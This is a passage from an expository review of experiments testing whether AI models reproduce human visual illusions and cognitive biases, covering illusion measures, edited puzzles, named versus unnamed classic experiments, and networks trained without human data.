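For the two-sided illusions, Watanabe therefore used a measure called D:

D = answers naming the illusion side ÷ all answers naming a side

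The answers come from the normal and reversed images together. Suppose that the fins favor the top line in 100 normal images and the bottom line in 100 reversed ones. Three invented models might answer as follows:

| Model | Normal images | Reversed images | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the top | 100 top | 100 top | 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5 |
| Usually follows the fins | 85 top, 15 bottom | 15 top, 85 bottom | 170 ÷ 200 = 0.85 |
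| Nearly always says "same" | 5 top, 95 same | 5 bottom, 95 same | 10 ÷ 10 = 1 |

A fixed preference for one side gives a D of 0.5, because the preferred side is the illusion side in half the images. The last row shows a limitation of D. It leaves out the "same" answers, so it measures the direction of a model's choices but not how often the model reports an illusion or how large the effect is. Watanabe counted an illusion as stimulus-driven only if at least 10 percent of the answers named a side and the 95 percent confidence interval for D lay above 0.5. The model in the last row would fail the first condition.

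For the yes-or-no illusions, Watanabe calculated a stimulus effect:

stimulus effect = share of illusion answers on normal and reversed images − share of illusion answers on controls

If a model answers that the lines look bent in 90 percent of the Hering images and 10 percent of the controls, the stimulus effect is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If its answers indicate movement in 98 percent of both the illusion images and the controls, the effect is zero, because the answer doesn't depend on the inducers. An illusion counted as stimulus-driven if the confidence interval for this difference lay above zero.

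This subtraction has the same weakness as B in the first section. A model could also score 0.8 by recognizing the Hering figure from its radiating lines and repeating that the straight lines look bent. Reversing the inducers doesn't reveal this, because the expected answer stays the same. D is the stronger evidence against recall.

### What the models answered

The table gives the main results. Watanabe doesn't report the D averages for Sonnet with thinking off, so those two figures are averages of the paper's published scores for the 13 illusions.

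| | Haiku, thinking off | Haiku, thinking on | Sonnet, thinking off | Sonnet, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion answers, physical fact | 13% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Illusion answers, truth stated | 71% | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| D, neutral wording | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| D, truth stated | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Stimulus-driven illusions, truth stated | 6 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 13 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
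| Real 10% differences detected | 77% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The models gave almost no answers that matched the illusion when asked about the physical fact, but they did give them when asked how the picture looked, even if they had been told the truth. Telling them that the picture was an illusion, or which kind of illusion it was or its name, didn't reduce these answers.

Haiku without thinking shows why D was needed. It gave many illusion answers after being told the truth, but its D was 0.55, so when it chose a side, the choice hardly depended on the inducers.

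Sonnet with thinking averaged 0.85, but its results on individual illusions were nearly all-or-nothing. Eight of the 13 two-sided illusions, including the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures, had a D of 0.98 or more. Three others had a D of about 0.5, including the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make two equal bars look unequal. Watanabe collected no human data, so some of these drawings might not fool people either. Shinozaki and colleagues had to drop their own Ponzo picture because it did not fool people.

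The false fact was a harder test because it contradicted the illusion. On the illusion images, 81 to 87 percent of the answers that named a side still chose the illusion side. This means little for Haiku without thinking, which tended to choose the line the prompt had not called longer even on control images without fins. It apparently took "even so" to mean that the looks would contradict the stated fact. On the same control images, Sonnet agreed with the false statement in 84 percent of the answers that named a side. The fins therefore outweighed a statement that Sonnet otherwise tended to follow.

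### Figures that gave the same answer without the illusion

The models also gave the illusion answer for some controls. The Kanizsa figure has notched disks at the corners of a triangle, and people see a bright triangle between them with no drawn edges. Watanabe turned the notches outward, which removes the effect, but the models still reported a triangle 90 to 100 percent of the time. They also reported movement in the Ouchi pattern after Watanabe had removed the difference in orientation that makes it seem to move.

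The Fraser spiral and the Pinna-Brelstaff rings gave similar results. In a check before the main experiment, the illusion's name and typical answer appeared in summaries of the models' thinking before the models gave their own answers. This is good evidence that the models recognized these figures and repeated what is usually said about them. Like Ullman's altered images, the drawings were new but still recognizable.

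The results for the rotating snakes, a still pattern of rings that appear to turn, are more complicated. Between 92 and 100 percent of the models' answers described the control as turning, although people don't see it move. Yet on the illusion images, answers from Sonnet with thinking matched the direction predicted by the order of light and dark segments, with a D of 0.99 under the neutral wording. Haiku's answers gave the same direction regardless of the order.

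Watanabe treats Sonnet's answers here as a case where D separates knowledge from the effect of the stimulus. The answers show that Sonnet used a detail of the picture, but it could have used that detail to apply a known rule about which way such patterns appear to turn. Sonnet also reported rotation where people see none, so a D close to 1 is poor evidence that anything appeared to turn for it.

### What the physical question leaves unsettled

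The models answered accurately about the physical fact, but in the illusion images the true answer was also the textbook correction, so a model could have given it from memory. Their accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the inducers had no effect on their estimates.

Watanabe's 10 percent differences appeared only in controls without inducers, so they show that the models could compare bare lines but don't resolve this. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5 often detected differences in their controls but reported equality when the inducers were restored. Watanabe never combined inducers with a real difference, so that design has no equivalent test.

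Firestone and Scholl recommend tasks in which success depends on how people perceive the stimulus, instead of relying only on their descriptions. Here, an experimenter could keep the fins and vary the true lengths in small steps. Suppose that the fins make the top line look 10 percent longer than it is. The two lines will look equal when

1.1 × length of top line = length of bottom line

which means that the top line is really about 9 percent shorter. The experimenter asks which line is actually longer and finds the point at which the model's answer changes. If its estimate is accurate, that point will be at equal lengths. If the fins distort its estimate as in this example, the point will be where the top line is 9 percent shorter. A model that recites the correction will keep answering "same" across a wide range. Swapping the fins should then move a distorted estimate's changeover point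 in the opposite direction.

This would measure the shift without using the word "looks".

### Longer to whom?

Moll and Tomasello (2011) note that people sometimes use "look like" to say what is probably true, as in "Looks like she's home!", and sometimes to contrast appearance with reality, as when they say a plastic flower looks real. Someone asked "Which line looks longer?" might therefore take it as a request to guess the lines' lengths or to describe how they appear.

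It also doesn't mention a viewer. Rudolph explains in *Acquaintance and Evidence in Appearance Language* that a person who says how something looks normally implies that they have seen it. But speakers sometimes adopt another point of view, at least with words for taste. Rudolph's example is someone who calls a new dog food tasty because the dog gobbles it up. A model might likewise adopt human viewers' point of view when it answers that the top line looks longer.

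The ambiguity matters little in experiments on people. A typical viewer gives the same answer whether she describes her own experience or how the lines look to people in general, because she is one of those people. With a model, the two answers could come from different sources.

Watanabe's results show that the models distinguished "is" from "looks", but not whose view they took "looks" to refer to. Shinozaki and colleagues tried to be more specific by asking how a figure "appears subjectively to you". They acknowledge having no independent evidence that models reliably understand the difference between "appears" and "is". The added "you" may not help much, since it was also ambiguous in the gambling experiment.

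Warning the models not to be fooled by appearances reduced illusion answers, especially with thinking, although the question was still about how the picture looked. A warning doesn't make the Müller-Lyer lines look equal to a person. The models may have taken the warning as a cue to report the true lengths, as a cautious person might. The reduction therefore suggests that their answers depended on how they interpreted the question, but it doesn't show that they weren't subject to the illusion.

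### A rule about what people see

Watanabe gives three reasons to think the illusion answers may be more than remembered facts about famous figures: the drawings were new, the answers reversed when the inducers were reversed, and the models could answer correctly about physical facts and real differences. For Sonnet and the Müller-Lyer figure, the first two reasons are strong evidence against recall of a particular picture. Sonnet's D was 1.00 with thinking on or off, before and after it was given the truth, and the models correctly called the bare lines equal.

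A learned rule would produce the same results:

1. Recognize that the picture is a Müller-Lyer figure.
2. Find the line with the spreading fins.
3. Answer that this line looks longer.

The rule works for new colors and sizes, switches its answer when the fins are swapped, and doesn't give the illusion answer when there are no fins. A model that uses the rule is modeling the bias and need not be subject to it. The third reason doesn't exclude the rule either, because a model can compare lines accurately and still predict how they look to people.

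The persistence of the illusion answer doesn't help distinguish the two explanations. Learning that the lines are equal corrects a person's belief about their length, so it is informative that the appearance survives. But the same fact gives a model no reason to change its prediction of what people see. The illusion answer should persist whether the model is subject to the illusion or follows the rule, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, as with Orne's simulators. The false fact has the same problem, because someone who knows that the fins have a strong effect could reasonably predict that they will outweigh a slight difference in length.

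Watanabe compares the gap between "what is" and "what looks" to cognitive impenetrability in people, but acknowledges that the models may equally have learned how people describe these figures, and that the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

With the neutral wording, Haiku's D for the Müller-Lyer figure was 0.47 without thinking and 0.84 with it. People don't need to reason to see the illusion, so this increase is weak evidence that Haiku may have been working out an answer from what it knew. But thinking might also have helped it inspect the picture or understand the question. Sonnet had a perfect score without thinking, so its result doesn't provide similar evidence.

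In the color-contrast illusion, identical patches look different because of the colors around them. Without thinking, Haiku almost always chose the side opposite to the one people choose (D = 0.00), so it wasn't correctly predicting what people see. With thinking, its D rose to 1.00. The surrounding colors may have shifted its quick estimates in a different direction from people's, or it may have applied a rule backward. Either way, counting only humanlike answers would have missed an effect of the surrounding colors.

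### What a question about people would add

None of the eight wordings explicitly asked for predicted human judgment. Adding one would bring in the two-question design: in a separate conversation, the experimenter could show the same image and ask which line most people say looks longer. The answers could combine in several ways:

| "Which line looks longer?" | "Which line do most people say looks longer?" | What the comparison would suggest |
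|---|---|---|
| Follows the inducers | Follows the inducers | Either explanation remains possible |
| No consistent direction | Follows the inducers | The model knows the human effect but doesn't use it to answer about appearance |
| Goes against the inducers' usual effect | Follows their usual effect | The answer about appearance isn't simply a prediction about people |
| Follows the inducers | No consistent direction | The answer about appearance doesn't come from a usable prediction about people |

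The most useful illusions for this would be those where the models departed from the human pattern. If Haiku without thinking correctly predicted people's answers about color contrast but still gave the opposite answer about appearance, it could hardly be treating the two questions as the same. Sonnet's answers to the two questions about the Müller-Lyer figure would probably match, which would not resolve the main uncertainty.

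Even a difference between the two answers wouldn't show that the inducers had shifted the model's estimate, because the two questions might have suggested different tasks, or the model might have had a default answer to one of them. The experimenter would still need the changeover test with real differences in length.

Human data on unfamiliar versions of the figures would also help. Watanabe released the program that draws them, which includes settings for the length and angle of the Müller-Lyer fins. A researcher could use it to create new combinations, measure how far each one shifts people's judgments, and compare those shifts with the model's changeover points and its predictions about people. The rule that spreading fins make a line look longer gives only the direction of the effect, not how its size varies between figures. If a model reproduced those sizes, that rule alone couldn't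 explain its answers, though the model might still have learned a more detailed rule.

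## Classic experiments with the name hidden and the content invented

A new drawing of the Müller-Lyer figure is still recognizable by its fins. Recognition is a bigger problem in text experiments, because the exact wording of a test may be in a model's training data, next to the published result. Experimenters can rewrite the material while keeping the structure of the test, and can vary whether the prompt names the experiment.

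### Puzzles edited until they were trivial

In the Monty Hall problem, a game show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that hides no prize, and the contestant does better to switch to the remaining door. *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong* (Williams and Huckle, 2024) used a version in which the host opens no door and offers a switch to door 2, so switching makes no difference. Claude 3 Opus called this the Monty Hall problem and answered that it is always better to switch. The question was one of 30 that Williams and Huckle considered easy. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest of the seven models, at 38 percent, while 14 people averaged 86 percent. But a question was included only if at least one model got it wrong, so the scores are poor evidence of how common such mistakes were.

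A model that fails an edited puzzle may be recalling the original, or it may be unable to solve the new one. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, separated these explanations by adding a third version. They made 97 famous puzzles trivial with small edits, and for 64 of them they also moved the trivial version to a new setting. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colors meet, both turn the third color, and it is impossible for all of them to end up the same. In the edited puzzle there are 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, which can pair off and all turn maroon. The third version has the same logic but is about fans of three soccer clubs. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the nine models:

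| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models did better in the new setting than with the familiar wording, so the resemblance to a famous puzzle was causing some of their errors. For o3 the difference was only about three puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 149 variants of 25 puzzles, and the best models likewise scored nearly perfectly on the originals but much lower on the variants.

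Newer models still have this problem, at least when they answer without extended reasoning. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in that mode, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one of their riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the edited version he leaves on Monday, and there is no trick. The models got 84.9 percent of the riddles right but only 50.7 percent of the edited versions. People showed the opposite pattern, getting 50.5 percent of the riddles and 80.5 percent of the edited versions right.

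The researchers also gave each model the first 40 percent of every riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it, and the less likely it was to solve the easy, edited version. This is strong evidence of recall, because skill at riddles shouldn't make a model worse at the easy version. The comparison with people is less informative because the researchers left out answers from people who already knew a riddle, so the remaining people couldn't have made the models' mistake.

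### Believable and unbelievable conclusions

A model can fail a textbook bias test without giving the answer a biased person would give. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models 12 classic tasks, ten times each. GPT-3.5 made the typical human mistakes most often, in 22 percent of its responses, but it made other mistakes in 44 percent. GPT-4 usually answered correctly, but it may have remembered the solutions because the tasks are so famous.

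Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) wrote new problems to avoid this in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, their study of how people's beliefs interfere with their logic. If all students read, and some people who read are professors, people tend to notice that it doesn't follow that some students are professors. They are much more likely to accept the equally bad argument that if all students read, and some people who read write essays, then some students write essays.

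The researchers gave the new problems to people and to several models. Both judged arguments more accurately when the believable conclusions were the valid ones. Among problems of the same type, those that were hard for people tended to be hard for the models. Recall of particular problems can't explain this. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the models may have copied errors that people make in writing. Or they may have learned to rely on believability because it helps them predict the next word, since most text is about believable things. In the second case the models would have a bias of their own, acquired in roughly the way people may acquire theirs. Later experiments found similar effects with more kinds of inference, but according to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), the mechanism was still poorly understood.

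Some of the problems used nonsense words, which shows how invented content can spoil a test. Believability induces the bias here, and a conclusion about nonsense words is neither believable nor unbelievable. Invented content is useful only if it keeps the feature that induces the bias.

### Two factors and four versions

Bose varied both the content and whether the model is told which experiment it is in. In the named versions, the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's message) might describe the model as a participant in a replication of Asch's conformity experiment. The unnamed versions present the same task as routine work. Each kind uses either the textbook material or invented material with the same structure, so every experiment has four versions.

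The possible sources of a humanlike effect should produce different patterns:

| Source of the effect | Unnamed, textbook | Unnamed, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own bias | Effect | Effect | Effect | Effect |
| Recall of the textbook result | Effect if the model recognizes the material | No effect | Effect | Little or no effect |
| Acting out a known script | Effect only if the model recognizes the experiment | Effect only if the model recognizes the experiment | Effect | Effect |

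A script is general knowledge of how people behave in a certain kind of experiment. Like the rule about spreading fins, it works on material the model has never seen and doesn't require the model to be subject to the bias.

The first row is based on the assumption that naming a bias doesn't prompt the model to correct for it. The third row becomes identical to the first if the model recognizes the experiment in every version without being told its name, so an effect in all four versions doesn't prove that the model itself has the bias. An effect that appears only when the prompt names the experiment is easier to interpret, because a model subject to the bias should also show it without the name.

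Bose completed five experiments this way. The conformity test used three models with downloadable weights: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The other four used only gpt-oss-120B, which is much weaker than the strongest current models, so the differences between experiments may be specific to that model. Some prompts also gave the model a character. An agreeable one was "warm, cooperative" and valued group harmony, while a skeptical one was independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others.

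The table shows gpt-oss-120B's results in four of the experiments, run without a character. The human figures come from earlier research, and each of the model's figures is based on 120 to 160 answers.

| Experiment | People | Unnamed, textbook | Unnamed, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | about 37% | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 39.2% |
| Framing | about 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.619 | 0.787 |
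| Anchoring | about 0.49 | 0 | 0.951 | 0 | 1.010 |
| Sunk cost | about 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Conformity

In the conformity test, five scripted participants gave the same wrong answer before the model's turn. The textbook task was to match the lengths of lines, and the invented one was to match strings of symbols. gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the experiment's name was hidden, but when the name was given, it did so in most of the line trials and in 39.2 percent of the symbol trials.

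When the model conformed, it stated the correct answer and then overrode it. In one case it wrote that it was following the group's consensus although the correct line was 15 units long. A model's explanation of its own answer may be inaccurate, but here the group evidently changed the model's answer without making it misjudge the lines. If the model had only been recalling Asch's experiment, it would have conformed little with strings of symbols, so it was probably applying something more general. But the effect shrank by half with the symbols, which suggests that the familiar material also contributed.

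The two Llama models almost never conformed in any version unless the prompt gave them the agreeable character. These are the conformity rates with that character and the experiment's name:

| Model | Textbook | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.2% | 3.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 96.7% | 85.8% |

Testing Llama 70B only with lines would have seemed to replicate Asch's result. But the effect nearly vanished with new content, as expected if the model was recalling the experiment. The models' ability to do the task may complicate this comparison, because the Llama models made errors in up to 10 percent of the symbol trials even without a group, and Bose only partly corrected for this. However, errors of that size can't account for a drop of 42 points.

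It is harder to say what the agreeable character contributed. Telling a model that it values group harmony is close to telling it to agree with the group. Such descriptions had a strong effect in another of Bose's experiments, left out of the main results, in which someone asked the model for a burdensome favor. The agreeable character always agreed and the skeptical one almost never did, whether or not the other party had done it a favor first. But if Llama 70B had only been obeying an instruction to be agreeable, it should have agreed about the symbols too. Perhaps the description made it more likely to act like Asch's subjects, but only when the task used Asch's lines.

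### Framing

The textbook framing problem is about a disease outbreak. People choose between a sure result and a gamble with the same expected value. When the options describe how many people will be saved, most choose the sure result, and when they describe how many will die, most choose the gamble. Bose's invented version was about failures in a fictional logistics system. The effect is the difference between two proportions:

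framing effect = share choosing the sure option when the wording is about gains − share choosing it when the wording is about losses

When the prompt for the disease problem named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B chose the sure option 99.4 percent of the time with the gain wording and 37.5 percent with the loss wording, an effect of 61.9 percentage points. Without the name, the model almost always chose the sure option with either wording.

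That near-zero effect could be misleading. If a model already chooses the sure option nearly every time, the gain wording can't raise that rate much, and a small push away from the option may not change any answers. The skeptical character provides a partial check, because with it the model chose the sure option only about half the time, which left room for a shift in either direction. With the experiment unnamed, the framing effect was then 0.037 for the disease problem and −0.144 for the invented one, so there was still no sign of the human effect. The check is only partial because the character may have changed more than the model's preference for sure options. When the prompt also named the experiment, the skeptical character reversed the effect, to −0.319 and −0.456.

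The word "framing" doesn't reveal which wording is supposed to go with which choice. If the prompt supplied only the name, the model must have drawn on what it knew about framing experiments to shift its choices in the human direction. The effect was even larger in the logistics problem, which a script would explain but a remembered percentage from the disease problem wouldn't. Bose suggests that the model may follow a script more freely when it has no specific remembered answer. The model may also have inferred from the name that it was being tested and given the answer that seemed to be expected. The four versions can't separate this explanation from the script.

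With only one disease scenario and one logistics scenario, any difference between the two stories might explain the increase from 0.619 to 0.787. The finding that the named effect was large in both is more reliable.

### Anchoring when there is nothing else to go on

The usual measure of anchoring compares the effects of a high and a low anchor:

anchoring index = difference between the estimates ÷ difference between the anchors

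If anchors of 100 and 500 lead to estimates of 200 and 400, the index is the difference between the estimates divided by the difference between the anchors, 200 ÷ 400 = 0.5, which is close to the human average. On general-knowledge questions, gpt-oss-120B's median index was exactly zero, with or without the name and whatever its character. On questions about invented commodities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the anchor. On 3 to 4 percent of the invented items, the model instead rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher.

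The new content removed the model's knowledge of the answer along with its familiarity with the test, so this result may not reveal a bias of the model's own that familiar questions had concealed. Anyone asked for the size of something that doesn't exist has only the number in the question to go on, and Bose acknowledges that repeating it may be rational. Even the norm is hard to define, because an imaginary quantity has no true value from which the answer could depart.

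The general-knowledge questions have the opposite problem. A model that knows the answer doesn't need to estimate, so an index of zero shows only that the anchor didn't displace a known fact. Anchoring in people is most interesting when they have partial knowledge, and most questions for which someone would want a model's estimate are ones the model can only partly answer from what it knows. Bose proposes testing models on questions they know different amounts about. It would also help to tell the model that the anchor was drawn at random. If its estimate of a real quantity still moved toward the anchor, the shift would clearly be an error.

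### Sunk costs and refusals

People are more likely to continue a failing project if they have already put money into it, although the money is gone either way. Bose measured this sunk cost effect by adding or removing a sentence about past investment. The sentence made no difference in 9 of the 12 combinations of name, content and character, and the largest difference was 0.019.

Bose calls this the clearest result in the study, but the stories stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective, which nearly gives away the answer. The model may well be immune to sunk costs, but a story with more evenly balanced prospects would be a better test. Giving Bose's stories to people would also be useful, since they might not show the usual 35-point effect on these stories either.

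The fifth experiment was about favoritism. In the classic version, the experimenter divides people by whether they prefer paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and they then tend to give more to members of their own group. Bose's invented version assigned nonsense group names by a coin flip. Without a character, gpt-oss-120B often refused to divide anything between the groups:

| Refusals | Unnamed | Named |
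|---|---|---|
| Klee and Kandinsky | 14.4% | 23.8% |
| Invented groups | 19.4% | 10.0% |

With either character, it refused at most 4.4 percent of the time. When the prompt named the experiment and the character was agreeable or absent, the answers it did give showed favoritism of 0.215 to 0.248 for the painting groups and 0.134 to 0.146 for the invented ones. The human figure is about 0.35.

These averages are unreliable because the refusals may not be random. Suppose that, without refusals, a model would divide the points evenly in 80 of 100 conversations and give everything to its own group in the other 20. Its average favoritism would be 0.20. That average falls to zero if the model refuses in the 20 unfair cases, and rises to 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25 if it refuses in 20 of the fair ones. Bose nearly missed the refusals because the program that read the answers looked for straight apostrophes and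 the model used curly ones, so the refusals first appeared in the data as unreadable responses.

### Giving the experiment the wrong name

The name had the largest effects in the study. The model may have recognized the experiment and acted as its subjects do. The name may instead have worked as an instruction, because a prompt that mentions a "conformity experiment" contains a strong hint about what to do when everyone else agrees.

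The model showed no anchoring on known facts and no sunk cost effect, even when the prompt named those experiments. So if the name works as an instruction, the model follows it only in some tasks.

Bose proposes a further test, not yet run, in which the prompt gives the wrong name. For example, it might announce an anchoring study and then present the conformity task. That particular pair may not be ideal, because the group's wrong answer could itself serve as an anchor, and the two experiments would then lead to the same response. It would be clearer to call the framing problem a conformity experiment, since it has no group to follow. Adding a prompt that mentions an unspecified study would make the results easier to interpret:

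| What the prompt for the framing problem mentions | If the name determines the behavior | If any mention of a study leads the model to identify the test |
|---|---|---|
| A framing experiment | Effect | Effect |
| A conformity experiment | No effect | Effect |
| A psychology study | No effect | Effect |
| No study | No effect | No effect |

If the name does determine the behavior, it could act either as an instruction or as the cue for a script. To distinguish these in the conformity task, an experimenter could call it "Asch's line study", which identifies the experiment without using the word "conformity". A model that conforms as often as before would have to know what happened in Asch's study.

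The model may also have recognized an experiment that the prompt didn't name. It never conformed in the unnamed line task, but it may have known that the task was Asch's and answered correctly anyway. Orne interviewed his subjects afterward to learn what they had guessed. An experimenter could similarly ask the model, in a copy of the finished conversation, which famous experiment, if any, the task resembles. The model might work this out only when asked, so a correct guess would be weaker evidence that it recognized the task during the experiment than a failure to guess would be that it didn't.

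### How new is invented content?

Bose wrote the invented versions to share little wording with likely training text, but can't verify that the training data contained nothing similar. The completion test that Fascendini and colleagues used can show that a model has memorized a passage, but a model that fails it may still have learned from something similar. New wording also leaves the structure intact, so a model may recognize Asch's experiment when five people agree on an obvious mistake, whether they are looking at lines or symbols. Bose has now published all the material, so later models may have been trained on it.

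New content is most informative when researchers also collect new human answers, because a model can't have read results that nobody has published. Researchers rarely do this. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review in which only one of 53 studies compared models' predictions with people's on new scenarios. Bose didn't test people either, so we don't know whether the logistics story would affect them more than the disease story does, as it did the model.

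*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an experiment in which people and models judged whether someone had broken a rule, such as a restaurant's ban on dogs, when the rule's wording and purpose conflicted. It used cases from an earlier study and new ones the researchers wrote, which weren't online until after the models' training data ended. People's answers to some of the new cases differed unexpectedly from their answers to the old ones, and the models' answers differed in the same way, which rote memory of the earlier study can't explain. But new content alone can't show whether the models judged the cases as people do or were good at predicting people's judgments.

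## Changing what a model has read about human bias

Rewriting an experiment may hide the test from a model, but it doesn't change the model's information about people. Researchers can remove that information by training a model on material that contains nothing about human judgment, or add to it by giving a model reports of how people choose.

If a system with no information about people still shows a bias, something other than modeling people can produce that bias. This doesn't establish what produces the same bias in a language model, which may still be modeling people.

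Adding information tests for influence in the opposite direction. If a model's own choices change after it reads what people chose, and nothing it read bears on the merits of the options, then its modeling of people has affected its own judgment. Again, this shows only that such an effect is possible. The biases the model had before reading may have another source.

Removing human bias from a language model's training data is difficult because ordinary writing displays biases as well as describing them. Deleting every psychology textbook would leave the forum posts by people who turned down a good bet because they couldn't stand to lose. It is easier to train a small system from scratch on something other than ordinary text.

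### A model trained only on arithmetic

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, built Arithmetic-GPT, which works like a large language model but has only about 10 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They trained it on a million randomly generated equations, such as 30\*0.79−261\*0.83=−192.93. Equations like this give the expected value of a gamble or the present value of delayed payments. The training data therefore covered the arithmetic behind a rational choice but included no human choices.

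In the main version, amounts and probabilities appeared about as often as they do in everyday life. Small amounts were more common than large ones, as in debits from British bank accounts, and probabilities near 0 or 1 were more common than those in between. Another version used all amounts and probabilities equally often.

The researchers then gave the model the calculations for options that people had chosen between in earlier experiments, and recorded its internal activity without asking it to choose. They fitted a formula that uses this activity to predict the share of people who picked each option. The table shows how much of the variation in human choices the formula explained on problems not used to fit it, for the largest dataset of each kind.

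| Source of the prediction | Gambles | Delayed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, everyday numbers | 57.7% | 83.7% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, all numbers equally common | 56.4% | 81.5% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, everyday numbers but no answers in the equations | 38.5% | 68.3% |
| Arithmetic-GPT before any training | 33.1% | 50.4% |
| A network trained directly on human choices | 62.3% | 84.9% |

Arithmetic-GPT predicted human choices almost as well as the network trained on them. When the researchers tested the models on the same gambles used to fit them, Arithmetic-GPT explained 70.8 percent of the variation in people's choices, compared with 51.5 percent for prospect theory, a leading psychological account of risky choice.

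However, training the formula on human choices gave it information about people's biases. If people avoid losses, the formula can learn to give losses extra weight, as long as the model's activity distinguishes losses from gains. Even an untrained model's random activity explained half of the variation in choices about delayed payments.

The study also shows how little this method reveals about a model's own choices. Zhu and colleagues applied it to Llama 3 70B, an ordinary language model, without holding out any gambles. The model's internal activity explained 66.2 percent of the variation in people's gambles, but its own choices explained only 14.2 percent. On test equations with everyday numbers, Arithmetic-GPT gave the correct answer an average probability of 97.8 percent. If it could answer questions about which gamble pays more on average, it would presumably be right nearly every time,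 and its B_own would be close to zero.

Some of Zhu and colleagues' evidence doesn't depend on fitting human choices. They arranged numbers on a single scale according to how similarly the model represented them. Probabilities near 0.5 were bunched together, and losses were more spread out than gains. On this scale a loss counted 1.4 times as much as an equal gain, compared with the classic estimate of about 2.25 for people. The version trained on evenly distributed numbers showed less humanlike distortion, which suggests that how often numbers occur in everyday life can produce something like human loss aversion in a network. But that version predicted people's choices between gambles almost as well, so the distortions can't be the main reason the predictions succeeded.

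A better test of the model's own judgment would fit the formula to pick the option with the higher expected value, without any human data, and then check whether the remaining errors resemble people's. Arithmetic-GPT is good evidence that arithmetic training produces internal activity useful for predicting people's choices, but weak evidence that it produces biased judgment.

### Illusions in networks that have never read anything

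Some image networks give cleaner evidence because their output is already an estimate of something in the world. The best-known results come from small networks built in 2018 and 2019.

In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction* (2018), Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues trained a network to predict the next frame of a video, using about 530,000 frames from cameras that visitors to Disney World wore on their caps. They then showed it 20 identical copies of the rotating snakes picture and had it predict the next few frames. Since the picture is still, the correct prediction is the same picture each time.

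The predicted frames instead contained a slight rotation in the direction people see. In a picture with four rings, some of which appear to turn clockwise and others counterclockwise, the network predicted the direction people see for every ring. The average movement between predicted frames was 0.081 pixels, compared with 0.013 for a control picture with the same shapes and colors in a different order. People see no rotation in the control, and the network predicted none. By contrast, the vision-language models that Watanabe tested in 2026 usually described their control as turning.

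The movement was tiny and didn't exactly match what people see. People don't usually see a ring turn while they are attending to it, so they would be very unlikely to see all four turn at once. Still, the network had no captions to repeat and no information about what viewers report. *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images* (Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up with 1,500 images, reports that such networks clearly separated a group of illusory images from the rest.

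This illusion may not require learning. Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020), in *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity*, reproduced it with an array of standard motion detectors whose responses level off as the signal gets stronger. Their model has no adjustable settings and also predicts the weak reverse illusion that people see at certain shades of gray.

In *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018) studied illusions of brightness and color. They trained three very simple networks on photographs: one to remove visual noise, one to sharpen blurred pictures, and one to correct the color of the lighting. They then gave the networks five classic illusions, most of which contain identical gray targets that look different because of their surroundings. A network reproduced an illusion if the targets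 in its output picture differed in the direction people see. The noise-removing and sharpening networks each reproduced four of the five gray illusions, and the color-correcting network reproduced three. The sharpening and color-correcting networks both reversed the illusion in which large squares sit among smaller ones.

A larger study the next year complicated this result. In *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019) found that simple networks shifted in the human direction about 80 percent of the time. But a 17-layer network designed for practical noise removal changed the pictures very little, and most of its brightness shifts weren't in the human direction.

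The researchers also ran a version of a color-matching experiment that psychologists use with people. They gave the network a colored patch on, say, a red background, then searched for the patch on a neutral background that produced the same response. A red background makes a patch look less red to people, but most of these networks responded as if the patch had become redder. In the four-layer networks, the shifts were about as large as people's but in the opposite direction.

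The reversed shifts are especially good evidence that the networks weren't modeling people, since a good imitation would have shifted in the same direction as people's judgments. Claude Haiku 5.5's reversed answers about color contrast might have come from a similar shift in how the model processes images. The reversed shifts are also a reason to be careful about the humanlike ones, because a network can match people on one illusion for reasons that make it differ from them on another.

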